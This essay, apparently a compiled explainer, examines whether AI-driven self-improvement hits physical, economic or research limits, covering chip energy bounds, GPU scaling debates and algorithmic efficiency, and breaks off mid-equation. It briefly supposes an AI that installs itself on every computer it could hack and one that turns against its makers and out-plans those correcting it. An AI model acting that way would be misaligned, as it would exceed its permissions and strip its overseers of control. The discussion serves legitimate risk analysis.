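# Can AI push technology past its limits, and does evolution show that intelligence has a ceiling?

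## What is the dispute, and what counts as a limit?

An *intelligence explosion* is a period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Whether one could happen, and how far it could go, depends on obstacles such as the laws of physics, the price of chips and electricity, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and a possible ceiling on intelligence itself. People on different sides of the dispute often agree on most of the facts, but disagree about which obstacles a smarter researcher could overcome and whether natural selection has already brought the human brain close to the best a mind can be.

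The statistician I. J. Good named this idea the "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on, leaving people nothing to invent. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, finds the same mechanism in Good's writing from 1959. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he did not guess at the principles of its successors because machines, not people, would choose them. He also thought the first such machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

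The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the reasoning explicit premises. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that AI at the level of an average human will lead to AI above the most intelligent human, which will lead to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. ("Singularity" is the popular name for the explosion and for the break in history that it would bring.) Chalmers also describes a version that runs to infinity. Suppose human-level machines need two years to design processors twice as fast, then use those processors to design the next ones. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, the next three. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite value. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out; a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop it. He makes the weaker claim that physics sets a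 limit somewhere and that human thought is probably nowhere near it.

The standard objection is that every growth curve flattens. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) uses the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026, but the projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that fast growth today does not show that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow by three OOMs, a factor of a thousand.

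### The dispute in two forum posts

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a short post by the user hippke on the forum LessWrong, bases the objection on energy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle intellectual work in general, not only one task.) hippke makes two assumptions. The first is that no practical machine can get around the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must release as heat, so computing always uses energy. The second is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, because work never divides perfectly among processors, running a chip faster takes disproportionately more power, and adding identical agents does not speed up most jobs in proportion to their number. hippke adds that algorithms will also stop improving at some point.

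hippke gives the energy assumption a probability of 90% and the assumption about slow returns about 80%, which makes 72% for both if they are independent. The picture that follows is of a machine with an intelligence of 200 points that draws one kilowatt, where a few more points might take ten times the power. Eventually nobody would pay for the next step, and hippke expects that moment to come before a singularity.

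Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, covers more ground. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, wrote for the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He starts with bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they meet the side of the petri dish, and then asks the question that matters: when does the curve for AI bend? If it bends only after AI has used up the resources of the universe, he concedes, the bend comes too late to help anyone. He thinks it will bend at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", and he names five constraints:

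- Computing power: chips are improving more slowly than they used to.
- Algorithms: they can become cheaper to run but never free, since nobody will train a billion parameters with a single subtraction.
- Data: developers have already used much of the best written material.
- Scientific progress: new knowledge comes from testing ideas in the world, and the tests take time.
- Predictability: small changes in a complex system have large effects, so even a mind a thousand times smarter than ours could not forecast it far ahead.

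Hartmann points out that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who predicts endless exponential growth must assume there are no constraints. He ends by putting AI's upper limit at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who has memorised everything humanity knows.

Both posts depend mainly on the step from "growth will stop" to "growth will stop near us", and readers attacked that step. Thomas Larsen, replying to Hartmann, agreed that progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level. Steven Byrnes similarly told hippke that the two assumptions imply that growth breaks down at some point, and asked where "before a singularity" comes from.

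### The two arguments as premises

Hartmann anticipates one answer to his point about chips, namely that people may be reaching the limits but AI will be smarter and will figure it out. Spelled out, this is the research argument:

1. Progress in computer hardware is slowing.
2. Part of the obstacle is a shortage of good research.
3. AI can supply that research.
4. Therefore progress continues.

The progress in the conclusion can come from better algorithms as well as better chips. Both increase *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new generation of chips performs twice as many operations per second, and a new training method needs a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute grows sixfold. Better algorithms could therefore keep effective compute growing for a while even if chips stopped improving.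 A large number of competent AI researchers who work quickly and never sleep might satisfy the third premise, even if none had deeper insight than the best human scientist. The argument also depends a good deal on how large the "part" in the second premise is.

The evolutionary argument points the other way:

1. A far stronger brain would have raised fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes.
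2. Natural selection could have found such a brain.
3. No such brain appeared.
4. Therefore such a brain is impossible, or too costly to be worth having.

hippke offered a cautious form of it in the discussion under the LessWrong post. Millions of years of evolution brought our ancestors to the human range, roughly IQ 50 to 200. Perhaps intelligence can go a thousand times higher, hippke wrote, and perhaps it levels off at 210; nobody knows. Another forum post, *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, reaches a related conclusion by comparing AI with other hard technologies. Engineers who work on fusion know that it is possible, because stars do it. Some species resist cancer, and some do not age. A superintelligence has no natural example, so building one might take as much effort as fusion and anti-ageing treatment combined, or might not be possible at all.

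The fourth step of the evolutionary argument is that a far stronger mind is either impossible for any physical system or required more resources than animals could spare. If it is impossible, machines cannot have one either. If animals only lacked the resources for it, the implications for AI depend on which resources were scarce, since a data centre does not have to run on the food an animal can find. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about machines only with the further premise that whatever held brains back also holds machines back.

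The research argument is about whether progress continues, and the evolutionary argument is about where it ends. Both conclusions could be true, in which case AI researchers would quickly bring AI to a ceiling slightly above human ability, and progress would stop there. Both could also be false, if the ceiling is very high and progress towards it is very slow.

### Five kinds of limit

"Limit" covers at least five different things in this debate, and they respond differently to more or better research.

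A *fundamental limit* is a bound that the laws of physics or mathematics place on every possible design. Examples are the speed of light and, for any computer that erases information, the Landauer limit. A superhuman physicist might discover that we had a law wrong, but if the law is right, no amount of intelligence can get past the limit it sets.

A *paradigm limit* applies to one way of building things, and a different design may get past it. People often mistake paradigm limits for fundamental ones because engineers encounter both as physical constraints. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Atoms can't be made smaller, which restricts devices that depend on shrinking transistors. The current argument about graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, also concerns a paradigm limit. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*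 (Dettmers, 2025) takes the pessimistic side. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026), a podcast episode in which he debates the engineer Dan Fu, Dettmers blames the movement of data in and out of memory. Fu responds that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, according to a summary in *Research POV* (2025), published by his employer, Together AI. A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that GPUs may have reached their limits, but analogue hardware built from memristors, another electronic component, promises to be orders of magnitude more efficient. The reader may be too hopeful about memristors, but the objection is relevant because a limit on GPUs is a limit on computers only if no other hardware can do the same work.

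An *economic limit* is the point at which the next step is possible but not worth its price. hippke's machine faces this kind of limit, since a few extra points mean a tenfold power bill. A chipmaker that knew how to build a better factory but could not raise the money would face one too. Economic limits move when prices fall or the reward grows.

*Research difficulty* is the tendency of discoveries to become harder as the easy ones run out. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. He stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it, though better or more numerous researchers may still discover more than their predecessors did.

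The last kind of limit is on *how much more a mind can achieve* with each gain in its ability to think. Hartmann's point about prediction is an example, and such a limit could exist even if intelligence itself had no ceiling. If forecasts of weather or politics become unreliable within days because nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough, a mind far beyond ours might still have only a modest advantage over us in those areas.

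AI cannot pass a fundamental limit, and the research argument does not depend on its doing so. The open question is whether the obstacles ahead are fundamental, and few of those in the two posts clearly are. Hartmann's slowdown in chips is mainly a paradigm limit. His points about algorithms, data and experiments are mostly about research difficulty, though algorithms have some absolute floor that nobody has located. hippke starts from a fundamental limit but then puts a price on it, about one euro for 10^22 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A commenter objected that this figure came from conservative assumptions about current human technology, and put the chance that they hold as physical limits below 1%. If the commenter is right, hippke's calculation treats a paradigm limit as a fundamental one.

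### Why early growth says little about the ceiling

It would be convenient to settle the matter by looking at how fast AI is improving now. A simple model shows why that does not work. The logistic curve, the standard S-shape, follows the equation

dI/dt = gI(1 − I/K)

Here I is the level of intelligence, with human level set at 1, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant g is the growth rate when nothing limits it, and K is the ceiling. While I is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As I approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

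For a system at one hundredth of human level (I = 0.01), the bracket is 0.995 if the ceiling is twice human level (K = 2) and 0.99999999 if the ceiling is a million times human level (K = 1,000,000). The growth rates differ by about 0.5%, which is far too little for any measure of AI progress to detect. Yet machines would end up at a level 500,000 times higher under the second ceiling than under the first.

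The difference between the low and high ceilings becomes visible late. Under the low ceiling, growth has slowed by 5% when the system reaches a tenth of human level, and by half when it reaches human level. If the system doubles every year at the start, it goes from a hundredth of human level to human level in about 6.6 years under the high ceiling and about 7.6 under the low one. This one-year delay is the only sign of the low ceiling before the system reaches human level.

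The model is crude. It assumes that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, an assumption Chalmers also makes and admits is open to question. It also holds K fixed, whereas a paradigm limit rises when someone invents a different design. These flaws do not make the inference from early growth sound, though, because a ceiling that can move is harder to estimate from the start of a curve than a fixed one.

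Nearly everyone grants that growth has a ceiling, but the consequences depend far more on its height than on its existence. In a reply to hippke, Byrnes imagines self-improvement that lasts one week and peters out after ten doublings beyond human intelligence. It leaves behind AI that costs a dollar an hour, beats people in every cognitive domain as soundly as AlphaZero beats them at chess, and has installed itself on every computer it could hack. Byrnes would call that a singularity without hesitation. Ten doublings are a factor of 1,024, and in the logistic model a ceiling at that height slows growth at I = 0.01 by a thousandth of one percent. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, similarly argues, against scepticism like Thorstad's, that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety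 as the strong one and much easier to support.

If the ceiling on intelligence is only slightly above human ability, an AI system that turned against its makers would be dangerous, but people using ordinary institutions and other machines would have a reasonable chance of containing it. If the ceiling is orders of magnitude higher, such a system could out-plan everyone who tried to stop it, and people might never get to correct a mistake in how they built it.

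## How far are today's computers from the limits of physics?

The best AI chips perform roughly 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule. Physics permits about three million times as many from a computer that erases its intermediate results, as commercial computers do, and possibly more from one that does not. Chips of the present kind will probably become only a few hundred times more efficient. Closing most of the gap would therefore require research into computers that work differently, and nobody knows how much of it can be closed at a reasonable price.

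### The least energy a bit can cost

A simple thought experiment gives the size of the Landauer limit. Picture a memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means ending with the molecule on the left, wherever it began. One way to do this is to push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle of the box. The molecule keeps striking the piston, so the push takes work. A gas of one molecule has pressure kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

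W = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2

The temperature stays constant, so the molecule's energy doesn't change, and all of the work has left the box as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that no other method of erasure can release less heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum heat is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

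Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, converts this into arithmetic operations:

1. One joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it discards 8 bits. Intermediate steps discard a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10.
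3. Dividing one by the other gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so the gap is a factor of three million, or 6.5 OOMs.

The figure for today's chips is a little high. NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, has a peak speed of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a power rating of 1,100 watts, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). That is about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which widens the gap to almost 7 orders of magnitude. The chip reaches 10^13 operations per joule only with 4-bit numbers.

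### Noise, logic and wires

A chip that used only kT ln 2 of energy per bit would not work, because heat jostles the electrons that store the bit. The chance that a random jolt carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit can't reliably hold its value.

Real chips need a far lower error rate. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Limiting errors to one per second therefore requires a barrier of about 44 kT, some 64 times the Landauer limit. This is within the one to two OOMs that *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows for reliability. (CMOS is the transistor technology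 in nearly all current processors.) A designer could instead tolerate more errors and correct them, but the correction circuits also use energy.

Any ordinary circuit also needs more than ten erasures per operation. Ho and colleagues examine a compact multiplier for 4-bit numbers with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or about 300 transistors. Even if only a tenth switch at a time, that is 30 switches for numbers with half as many bits as those in Forethought's calculation. Practical chips have far more circuitry to control what they compute and when. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

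Wires use more energy. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire and later discharges it, which uses CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. Ho and colleagues estimate that present-day wiring has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre and that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that length of wire once takes 2.4 × 10^−17 joules, or about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. The capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed since 2007, and better insulation could cut it by a factor of four at most.

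### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it is impossible to tell from a 0 which input produced it. A *reversible* gate keeps enough information to recover its input. One such gate leaves the first of two bits unchanged and replaces the second with a 1 if the two differed and a 0 if they matched. Applying it again restores the original pair. Similar gates on three bits are enough to carry out any calculation. A reversible computer can run a program, copy out the answer, and run the program backwards, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing anything.

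In electronics, the nearest practical approach is *adiabatic* switching. Ordinary transistor circuits lose their stored energy as heat when they switch. An adiabatic circuit charges and discharges gradually and recovers most of that energy. The loss per operation is roughly CV² × RC/t, where C is the capacitance, V the voltage, R the resistance and t the switching time, so running ten times slower cuts the loss to a tenth.

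At current prices, slowing chips down to save energy would cost far more than it saves. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If an adiabatic version ran ten times more slowly at the same price per chip, a buyer who wanted the same output would spend an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 on power. Slowing down would make sense only if chips became far cheaper relative to electricity.

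Reversible computing also faces technical obstacles. Signals in an adiabatic circuit have to arrive in step, which would require a substantial redesign, and Ho and colleagues leave such devices out of their estimate. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares brains and chips with physical limits, adds that reversible signalling along electronic wires would need superconductors, which the essay considers impractical for the foreseeable future. Noise would still flip some bits in a reversible machine, and correcting them means erasing the record of the error. Reversible computing could pass the ceiling that Forethought calculates, but nobody has shown by how much or at what cost.

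### The outermost bounds

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat, whereas the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, concerns the energy it contains. The theorem states that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R with energy E can store at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light.

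In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied such bounds to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10^16 joules and a top speed of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The B300 performs about 10^16. The Bekenstein bound for a sphere of that size is about 10^42 bits, but Lloyd's more careful count of the states the matter could take gave about 10^31. Nobody could build this computer, since its contents would be radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. The example mainly shows how far away the bounds on speed and memory are. Heat limits a room-temperature machine long before it comes near them.

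The speed of light already affects computer design. Ho and colleagues calculate that light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, and signals on a chip are slower. A machine with a faster clock must therefore either be smaller or spend more time waiting for data from its far side.

### Why silicon slowed down

For decades chipmakers improved computers mostly by shrinking transistors. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's original version was about the number of transistors per chip that gave the lowest price per transistor, and by that measure the trend ended some time ago. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, an article written when GPT-4 was new.

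Shrinking transistors also used to make them faster without raising the chip's power use, a pattern called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of s, and the voltage V falls by the same factor. The capacitance C also falls by a factor of s, so the energy used per switch, CV², falls by a factor of s³. The transistor can switch s times as fast, so its power falls by a factor of s². Since s² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip uses no more power than before. With s = 1.4, each generation offered twice as many transistors at 1.4 times the speed for the same heat.

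This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature even an ideal one leaks ten times more each time designers lower its switching threshold by 60 millivolts. Leakage was about 0.01% of the power used for switching when transistor features were a micrometre across, and about 10% at 100 nanometres. Horowitz (2014) reports that the basic switching speed of CMOS gates had improved a hundredfold over a long period, but according to Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Efficiency gains also slowed. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* gives a doubling time of 1.6 years up to 2000 and about 2.6 years afterwards, which reduces the gain over a decade from 76-fold to 14-fold.

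Transistor counts on NVIDIA's chips kept rising, but growth in transistor density slowed. Density rose about 2.5-fold from the Volta generation of 2017 to the Ampere generation of 2020, 1.5-fold from Ampere to Hopper in 2022, and 1.3-fold from Hopper to Blackwell in 2024, based on the transistor counts and chip areas in an NVIDIA presentation (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, mostly because it has twice as much silicon. NVIDIA had reached the largest single piece that lithography machines can print, so it joined two pieces together. Density rose less in this last step partly because Blackwell's manufacturing process is a refinement of Hopper's. Still, the industry's own roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 nanometres in 2022's most advanced process to 38 nanometres by 2037.

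Forecasts of limits in the chip industry have a mixed record. In the early 2000s the same roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a chip's power use. Engineers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, and leakage fell by orders of magnitude.

### The price of moving data

Arithmetic now accounts for a small part of the energy a processor uses. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist Hennessy lists typical energy figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1. Reading from the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip, takes 10, and fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. The instruction that tells an ordinary processor to do the multiplication takes another 20 to 40.

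A processor can save a lot of energy by executing fewer instructions and reusing each piece of data many times. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, which multiply grids of numbers, do both. The first version, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four grids in one clock tick, using 64 multiply-and-add operations. Most of the computation in a neural network is this kind of multiplication, which is why specialised chips improved so quickly at AI while ordinary processors stagnated.

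According to Asterisk, peak processor speed rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the rate at which memory chips can deliver data (their *bandwidth*) rose only 30-fold. Past a certain point, faster arithmetic units therefore spend more time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

### How much room is left in current chips

Ho and colleagues combine switching and wiring in one estimate. The energy of an operation is

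E = Q × N + C_L × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. In the second, C_L is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage, with one wire charged per switch. Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these, so the paper gives each a range. For example, voltage runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and switches per operation from 30 to 3,000. Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gives a spread of possible limits centred on 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers.

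The H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 is for 16-bit numbers, while the limit is for 4-bit numbers. A simple multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the width of its numbers, so 16-bit operations take sixteen times as much energy as 4-bit ones. The limit for 16-bit operations is therefore 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. According to Epoch AI's summary, Ho and colleagues give a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times, with an even chance that improvement ends before it reaches 200 times.

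The B300 has already achieved some of this improvement. At 16 bits, where it runs at half its 8-bit speed, it performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, which leaves room for a further improvement by a factor of about 140. At 4 bits, the remaining factor is about 370, because actual chips gain less from using fewer bits than the square rule implies. The top of the range is less reliable than the middle, because with the most optimistic values for wire length, capacitance and voltage, the energy stored on a wire would be smaller than the thermal noise on it, and the signal would be lost.

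This is a limit of the current paradigm, because Ho and colleagues exclude analogue and optical computing, reversible logic, and memristors or other devices that compute inside the memory. Forethought uses their estimate for the first 2 orders of magnitude of its hardware total and counts about 4 more between that estimate and Landauer's limit. Those 4 consist largely of margins for noise, control circuits and wiring, and a designer would have to reduce all of these margins to gain all 4.

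The estimate also explains the price floor in hippke's argument, about one euro for 10^22 FLOP. At the ten cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, a dollar therefore buys at most about 10^22 operations, even if the chips are free. hippke's floor is close to the probable limit of conventional silicon, and the Landauer limit is more than four orders of magnitude beyond it.

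At the current pace, chips would reach the middle of the estimate in the late 2030s. A 200-fold gain is a little under eight doublings, counted here from the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, by Epoch AI's Rahman, estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. AI researchers might get there sooner, but working faster within the same paradigm wouldn't raise the limit.

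### Lasting gains and one-off gains

Del Sozzo and colleagues give the fullest recent record of the trend. They collected data on 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential growth to each specification. For the fastest chip of each year, they found the following rates. (The row for operations per dollar comes from dividing growth in speed by growth in price.)

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
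|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 69% | 1.3 years |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 37% | 2.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 6% | 12.7 years |
| Launch price | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Power rating | 9% | 8.5 years |

The speeds are theoretical peaks, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation. The amount of arithmetic a buyer gets for the same money doubles about every two years, but the amount of bandwidth takes more than a decade to double (third and fifth rows).

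Some of the growth in arithmetic speed came from one-time changes. Until 2016, NVIDIA's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and used 32-bit units instead. Adding 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance by about a factor of ten. The fitted trend multiplies speed by about 12,000 over the eighteen years, or 69% a year. Without that factor of ten, growth would still have been about 48% a year.

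Gains from lower precision have an even clearer limit. A chip can do more operations with the same silicon if each number uses fewer bits, and designers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and the lower the precision, the harder it is to train a network without losing accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for counting each drop in precision as added speed, which they find nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

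NVIDIA has also shifted resources to AI from other uses. Performance on the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since declined. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat Blackwell's two joined pieces of silicon as one GPU, so the doubled silicon also counts as progress in the table, although a customer could previously have got much the same effect by buying two GPUs.

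More efficient transistors, shorter wires and cheaper manufacturing, by contrast, help every program, and later designs can build on them. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not separate out how much of the trend comes from these improvements, but the slowdown in density growth suggests that their share is shrinking.

### Dettmers's case and Fu's reply

In a December 2025 essay, Tim Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that all improvements since have come from features that "exhaust quickly", including 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, stacked high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers's own research was on low-precision arithmetic, and chip designers have adopted some of its results. He thinks further changes to number formats will only trade memory use against speed.

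He attributes this to the distance data has to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the resources needed to move data rise, by his account, with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents sit farther from the arithmetic units. He writes that memory already takes up nearly all the area of modern chips. Improvements in how racks of chips work together may continue for a while, but he expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027.

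Dettmers accepts that larger AI training runs produce better models, but he argues that each equal improvement in quality needs several times more computation than the last. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could pay for these improvements with roughly constant increases in spending. If GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially, and he thinks that can continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

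Del Sozzo and colleagues' data support part of Dettmers's argument. Bandwidth per dollar has barely risen, which fits his emphasis on data movement. His claim about performance per cost is harder to defend, because peak arithmetic per dollar rose quickly over the period as a whole, and he has to set aside most of the recent gains as one-offs to reach his conclusion. That is reasonable for number formats, which do run out, but less convincing for the list as a whole, because most of the inventions that kept Moore's law going, including the FinFET, were also one-offs. Dettmers needs to show that no further inventions are coming, and he cannot do that by listing the ones already used.

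Dan Fu's reply about underused chips relies on figures that Together AI reports. Leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and *inference*, or running a finished model, often uses less than 10%. He adds that models are a "lagging indicator" because those in use in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips.

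Better use of existing chips is also a limited, one-off gain, though inference has more room for improvement. Asterisk puts the best utilisation on an earlier NVIDIA chip, the A100, at about 60%. Going from 20% to 60% would triple useful output, equivalent to about three and a half years of improvement in operations per dollar.

Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same problem. Arithmetic units often stand idle because they are waiting for data, so low utilisation is evidence for Dettmers's memory wall as well as for Fu's spare capacity. Using that capacity depends on whether better software can reduce the amount of data that has to move. FlashAttention, a method Fu worked on, did this by reorganising a central step of language models so that the chip accesses its memory less often. Asterisk reports that FlashAttention tripled training speed on GPT-2, but that the usual gain is smaller.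 Fu also said in Turck's podcast that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip schedules its work. If so, the research argument already applies here, since the obstacle is a shortage of skilled programming and not a law of physics.

### The forecast against 2026

The one or two years Dettmers gave end between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict, but the evidence so far is against him. According to NVIDIA specifications cited by Spheron, a GPU rental company, each GPU in the 2026 Vera Rubin generation has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The previous generation's B300 has about 8. Dettmers considers bandwidth decisive, and it rose nearly threefold in one generation, compared with a historical trend of 30% a year. Published AI benchmark scores also kept rising through September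 2026, at about the same pace as in the previous two years.

Neither fact refutes Dettmers's view of the longer run. Peak specifications don't measure useful work, and the total memory per GPU is about the same as before. NVIDIA has published no power figure for a Vera Rubin rack, so outsiders can't confidently calculate the improvement per watt. Dettmers could also call the new memory standard another one-off. Rising benchmark scores may owe more to better training methods or higher spending than to better chips. But the developments of 2026 do count against the specific claim that GPUs had seen their last significant improvement.

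An older warning about memory has held up less well. Asterisk described a scenario in which memory bandwidth limited the computation in the largest training runs to a threefold increase by 2030, delaying a model of the scale expected of GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence of the model's size, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for the computation that large AI models demand. Even at the slower rate, that demand triples in about 16 months.

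### Better chips and more chips

Much of that growth came from buying more hardware. A company can double its computing power by using chips that are twice as fast or twice as many of the same chips. Using more chips needs no scientific discovery, but it takes factories, power stations and money, and doubling their number doubles energy use unless efficiency also improves.

Forethought estimates how far production could go from how much energy AI chips could use. In 2025, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI used 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of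 magnitude.

These figures are limits on energy supply, and Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation, cost and other human constraints. World energy use in 2021 was about 5 × 10^20 joules, an average of 16 terawatts. The 3,000-fold increase is already extreme, since it would take more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting that much would mean covering much of the land and sea with panels more efficient than today's. An economic limit would almost certainly stop growth before then.

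Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their estimated efficiency limit could perform about 10^35 operations with a year of the world's present energy supply. That is roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so much less energy would still be enough for enormous training runs. For AI developers in the next few years, the harder questions are how quickly anyone can build the chips and whether the results will be worth the cost.

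At the far end of Forethought's range, the speed of light becomes a serious constraint again. Computers spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance would be up to 16 minutes apart by radio. They could work on many separate problems at once, but a calculation in which each step depends on the last would run no faster than on a single cluster.

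## How much better could algorithms get on the same chips?

Each year, AI developers need several times less computation to train a model of a given quality, and nobody has proved how long that can continue. Forethought estimates that the remaining room for improvement is a factor of about a trillion, or 12 orders of magnitude. Only 5 of those orders of magnitude have a working example, the human brain. Most of the rest depends on how far a machine could improve on the brain's way of learning, which is what proponents of the evolutionary argument dispute.

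### Measuring an algorithm by the computation it saves

Researchers measure the efficiency of a training method, the software component of effective compute, by how much computation the method needs to reach a given test score. They usually call improvements in this efficiency "algorithmic progress", although the measure also includes gains from better training data.

Developers rarely go back and train an old method at modern scale, so researchers have to infer the savings from published models. That is awkward because newer models tend to have better methods and more computation at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two in stages. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

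C = k ln F + b

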